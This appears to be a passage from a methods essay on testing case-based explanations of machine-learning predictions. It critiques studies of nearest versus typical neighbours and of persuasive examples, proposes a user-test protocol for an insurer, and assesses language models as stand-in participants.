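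In that study, 163 people rated how correct the network's labels were, from 1 to 5. Of the 32 labels, 24 were wrong. Each participant saw half of the wrong labels with boxes and half without, always beside a similar training image. The network had labelled a photograph of a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon", and with boxes, people could see that it had picked out the lemons.

This was one of the ambiguous images, where participants tended to rate the predicted label as fairly correct even though the official label was different. In one of the two sets of images, highlighting with boxes raised the average rating of the ambiguous ones from 2.83 to 3.04. Kenny and colleagues conclude that highlighting, unlike showing the case alone, calibrates people's sense of how correct a label is.

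The evidence for this is thin. The ambiguous images were separated out after the ratings had been seen, and the result came from four images in one set. It was significant only with a one-tailed test (p = 0.036), and a two-tailed test would give about 0.07. Calibration also isn't the only possible reason for the increase. All these labels were officially wrong, so the boxes may just have made errors more persuasive. To find out, a researcher could ask people who haven't seen the network's label whether "lemon" is an acceptable description of the photograph. The boxes are helping if they raise the ratings only of labels that these people accept, but they are a risk if they also raise the ratings of labels that nobody would accept.

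Highlighting may be more useful to developers. In another example, the network labelled a zebra as a fence, and the boxes marked blue background and grass in both the new image and the training images. A developer who saw this would know to look for fences photographed against grass and sky.

### Nearest cases or typical ones

Nearest neighbours can make a model's mistake look reasonable. If a network classifies a badly written 4 as a 5, the nearest training images labelled 5 will probably be badly written 5s that look like this 4, and a person who doesn't know the digits may accept the label. Similarly, if a model missed an untreated pneumothorax, images of similar-looking healthy chests would make the mistake look reasonable.

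Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, show typical members of the predicted class instead. They make an average-looking image for each class by taking the median of every pixel, and work out which regions matter most to the network for that class. For each training image *x* in the predicted class *c*, the program then calculates

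$$L(x)=\sum_i\lVert M_i\odot(x-P_c)\rVert^2$$

where *P*<sub>c</sub> is the median image and each *M*<sub>i</sub> is a mask that keeps one important region and blanks out the rest. The program shows the three training images with the lowest totals. In the example, the person would see three clear 5s next to the bad 4 and could notice the difference.

In a user test, 98 English speakers each judged 36 predictions for handwritten digits in Kannada, a script of southern India. Half the predictions were wrong, and each was shown beside three training images. One group saw typical neighbours and the other saw nearest neighbours from a twin system.

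| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Typical neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong predictions (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of right predictions (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Predictions judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Predictions misjudged | 21% | 17% |
| Seconds per prediction | 15.7 | 12.9 |

Participants with typical neighbours were more sceptical of wrong predictions but not of right ones, and they were faster. The improvement from 65% to 70% is about two more predictions out of 36. Participants with typical neighbours didn't rate the explanations as more helpful or trust the system more, so a designer relying on ratings would have missed the benefit. The study had no group without an explanation, so it is unclear whether either kind of neighbour was better than none.

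Typical neighbours could also hide an unusual person's real peers. Ford and Keane didn't test this inference, but it follows fairly directly from the formula, which doesn't include the new image. The new image affects the ranking only by determining the predicted class and, if the program first narrows the search to nearby images, which images it ranks. In their measurements, typical neighbours were farther from the new image than nearest neighbours were (6.87 against 4.92).

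Suppose the insurer's model correctly predicts an accident for a night-shift worker, but the typical driver with that prediction is a teenager who drives in the daytime. If the worker is shown three such teenagers as examples, she will probably think the model has confused her with someone else, even if the data contain several night-shift workers who had accidents. The nearly identical ratings for correct predictions are some evidence against this worry, but an average over 18 digits could hide lower ratings for the few that were oddly written.

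Typical neighbours also varied less. The standard deviation of their distance from the median image was 0.73, compared with 1.03 for nearest neighbours. People who see typical neighbours may therefore think the class is more uniform than it is.

An insurer could show both kinds and label them "drivers most like you" and "typical drivers with this prediction". If the customer resembles neither, a reviewer should examine the prediction more closely. If she resembles the nearest cases but not the typical ones, she may belong to a small group, or the model may have made a mistake that looks plausible because of the nearest cases. The reviewer would then need to check how many similar cases there are and what happened to them.

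### When cases make wrong advice convincing

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested whether explanations help people decide when to ignore a model's advice. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and chose insulin doses with advice from a program. Some saw a rule. For example, the program advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. Others saw two past situations, a similar day at 7 degrees when the same advice had proved correct, and a day at 31 degrees when a normal dose had been correct.

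The researchers expected examples to be more persuasive than rules. The examples seemed to persuade people to follow wrong advice, which is the result Dodge cites, but the rules did too, so the problem is not limited to case-based explanation. Neither led to better decisions than advice without an explanation. In a separate experiment, rules slightly improved people's understanding of the program.

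The design of the examples may have made the problem worse. One of the two examples always showed a similar situation in which the same advice had been right, even when it was wrong this time. This could make wrong advice seem reliable. The other example didn't correct that impression, because it showed a situation in which different advice was right. A more useful warning would have been a similar day on which the program gave the same advice and was wrong.

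An experiment by Valerie Chen and colleagues in 2023 gave a more encouraging result. As Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) describe it in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, people predicted incomes from census records and occupations from short biographies. Their performance improved only when they got advice with similar cases, not when they got advice with the important features marked. Some of the improvement may have come from the advice itself, because the comparison group had no advice and the experiment, as described, doesn't show how people would have done with the advice alone.

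Overall accuracy can also hide a change in how people treat wrong advice. In an invented example with only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the question right.

| | Advice alone | Advice with cases |
|---|---|---|
| People follow right advice | 80% | 95% |
| People follow wrong advice | 40% | 75% |
| Right answers if 80% of the advice is right | 76% | 81% |
| Right answers if 50% of the advice is right | 70% | 60% |

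People behave the same way in the last two rows, but the cases appear to help in one test and do harm in the other. With these figures, cases raise overall accuracy only if the advice is right more than 70% of the time. Even then, people reject only 25% of the wrong advice when they see cases, compared with 60% when they don't. Cases could therefore do more harm than good for insulin doses, where one serious error may outweigh several small improvements. Researchers should report separately how often people follow right and wrong advice.

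### Why preferences are a poor guide

Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Designing effective explainable AI*, compared explanation layouts at a business lender and a car insurer. Three employees of each company ranked the designs and rated them on 11 qualities, such as ease of understanding and trustworthiness. At a workshop, four other specialists, including a compliance officer, divided an imaginary 100 dollars among the designs.

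For similar cases, the specialists gave an average of 47.50 dollars to the design that both companies' employees had ranked last. The insurer's employees preferred a design that showed the boundary between outcomes as a wavy line, and rated it 4.7 out of 5 for ease of understanding. Despite this rating, the line was misleading because it suggested that the model became less certain near the boundary, when the model gave only definite answers.

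Ten people are too few to show which layout is best, but some of their comments are reasonable starting points. They wanted the current case at the top left or otherwise prominent, and the cases ordered from left to right and top to bottom. They worried that showing many cases side by side would overwhelm the user. The researchers specified three to six similar cases, with both matching and contrasting outcomes. Experts who helped set the requirements also wanted explanations to reduce over-reliance on the model, but rankings and ratings can't show whether a design does that.

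### A protocol for testing case-based explanations

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) offer a better model for a test in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Their explanations name concepts, such as "close to cyclist", rather than show cases, but the questions they asked would work for either. On a test track, a self-driving car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The explanation indicated that the car had detected a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. The car still braked after the team removed the cone.

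They then showed recordings of such events to 9 experts and 30 other people. Before and after seeing the explanation, participants chose the most likely reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something in the scene changed. After seeing it, 35 of the 39 chose better reasons, and those who improved more on this task also tended to make better predictions. In a larger online study with 100 people, explanations improved awareness of surprising situations and did no harm in ordinary ones.

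An insurer could adapt this approach to similar cases as follows.

**Test participants should be the people who will use the explanation.** Customers and claims staff know different things and make different decisions. Volunteers who imagine having diabetes may not treat advice as patients would. In *The Role of XAI in Advice-Taking from a Clinical Decision Support System*, Du, Antoniadi and colleagues (2022) recruited healthcare practitioners to compare examples with explanations that show how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

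A user test should compare four randomly assigned groups: people who see no prediction, the prediction alone, the prediction with randomly chosen cases, or the prediction with similar cases. The last two groups should see the same number of cases in the same layout. If random cases work just as well as similar ones, the search for similar cases adds nothing. Random cases may include many with outcomes other than the predicted one, so a fifth group could see random cases with the predicted outcome. Comparing this group with the similar-case group would show whether similarity helps or people are just reacting to the outcomes.

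**Choose questions that can reveal a failure.** A random sample of customers would contain few errors and hardly anyone from a small group. A test with 40 questions could be divided like this:

| Drivers in the questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drivers | 10 | 10 |
| Exceptions to the pattern in the cases | 5 | 5 |
| Members of small groups | 5 | 5 |

An exception might be a driver who is on the road every night but whom the model accepts because of her long experience. A user test should draw each participant's questions from a larger pool and show half of them with the feature under test and half without, swapping the halves between participants. In the study of highlighted images, one set of photographs got higher ratings than the other, whether or not the boxes were shown. Without the swap, the boxes would have appeared to raise ratings in one group and lower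 them in the other.

**In one test, participants predict the model's output.** After showing them the explanations, researchers take the explanations away and describe new drivers. Participants say what the model will predict for each driver, and what it would predict if one feature changed, such as the share of night driving. Researchers should score the answers against the model's output, not against what happened to the driver. They should include plenty of drivers for whom the two differ, because otherwise a participant who knows about driving could score well without having learned anything about the model. They shouldn't tell participants which answers were right, since customers won't get that help either.

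The group that saw no predictions is a baseline for this task. Asking everyone a few of these questions before they see any explanation gives a second baseline. People may improve just from answering similar questions twice, so the improvement should be compared between groups.

**Users can be asked to judge individual predictions.** They see a prediction with its explanation and say whether they accept it. The evaluator counts how often each group accepts right predictions and how often it accepts wrong ones. Half of the predictions in the test are wrong, but the model's real error rate may be much lower, so estimating overall accuracy requires weighting the two figures by the real rate.

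A test can also ask users how far they think the pattern extends, for example, "Out of 100 customers who do more than 30% of their driving at night, how many will the model refuse?" If the true answer is 35, and people answer 45 on average after seeing only the predictions but 80 after seeing similar cases, the cases have increased the average error from 10 to 45 percentage points. People can overestimate the pattern even if they do well on the individual predictions, so this question needs its own score. It also helps to ask which kinds of driver the pattern doesn't apply to, since someone who names none is probably treating it as a rule.

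User tests should include separate results for small groups, because an explanation that improves the average by five points could still make things worse for night-shift workers. The inference about typical neighbours suggests that people might reject correct predictions about these workers more often than correct predictions about ordinary drivers, so the tests should check for this.

The insurer should work out the number of participants in advance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, it needs about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual significance level. Detecting a 5-point difference, like the one between nearest and typical neighbours, would take about 250 in each. Ratings of trust and helpfulness can go at the end as extra information, but the insurer shouldn't use them to choose an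 explanation.

### Language models as substitute participants

Such trials are slow and expensive. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley propose using language models that can also process images in place of human participants. They adapted five published studies of explanations and ran them on 14 models, mostly to see whether a model's scores ranked the explanations in the same order as the human scores. The rank correlation averaged 0.65, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order).

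They compare orders because a model can be wrong about every score and still rank the explanations correctly. Suppose people get 70% of questions right with cases and 65% without. If a model gets 90% and 83%, its errors are 20 and 18 points, but the order is right. If it gets 80% and 83%, its errors are 10 and 18 points, and the order is wrong. The order is sure to be right if

$$|e_1-e_2|<|h_1-h_2|$$

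where *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are the human scores and *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> are the model's errors. A designer can't check this without the human scores. The condition is also hardest to meet when the human scores are close together, as they probably will be for two ways of choosing similar cases. The researchers themselves warn that rankings are fragile when explanations overlap or people's scores differ little.

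Their most relevant test adapts the income task from Chen and colleagues. People did best with similar cases, next best with no advice, and worst with the important features marked. Four of the 14 models reproduced this order exactly. Nine had a correlation of 0.5 with the human order because two neighbouring conditions were swapped, and the last had 0.87.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Three conditions have only six possible orders, and three of those have a correlation of at least 0.5, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would do that well half the time. Fourteen independent models would be very unlikely to do so by luck, but these models probably learned from overlapping text, and they answered the same adapted questions. For the occupation task, the models were already so accurate without advice that an explanation could help little, and the main results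 exclude that task.

The average correlation was highest, at 0.76, for a study of film recommendations that measured how likely people said they were to see a film. Explanations based on viewers with similar tastes did best in that study. But the study measured persuasion, and an insurer that chose the most persuasive explanation could lead customers to accept more wrong predictions.

The researchers also found that 100 runs of a model were usually enough to get a stable ranking. On average, 93% of the pairwise comparisons matched those in the model's full set of answers. This shows the models are fairly consistent, but they could still make the same mistakes about people each time.

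The insurer also needs to know how many customers will accept a wrong prediction or over-generalise from three cases. A model can get both numbers badly wrong even if it ranks two explanations correctly. The researchers acknowledge that running one model many times doesn't necessarily reproduce the variety of a human population. That variety matters because what people infer from a case depends on what they already believe.

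Models are more useful for preparing a trial. The insurer could run the protocol on several of them to find ambiguous questions and obvious layout faults, then test the remaining designs with people. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley expect their method to complement user testing, not replace it. The insurer should also include at least one design that the models ranked low in the human trial, because otherwise it couldn't find out whether they had ranked the best design too low.
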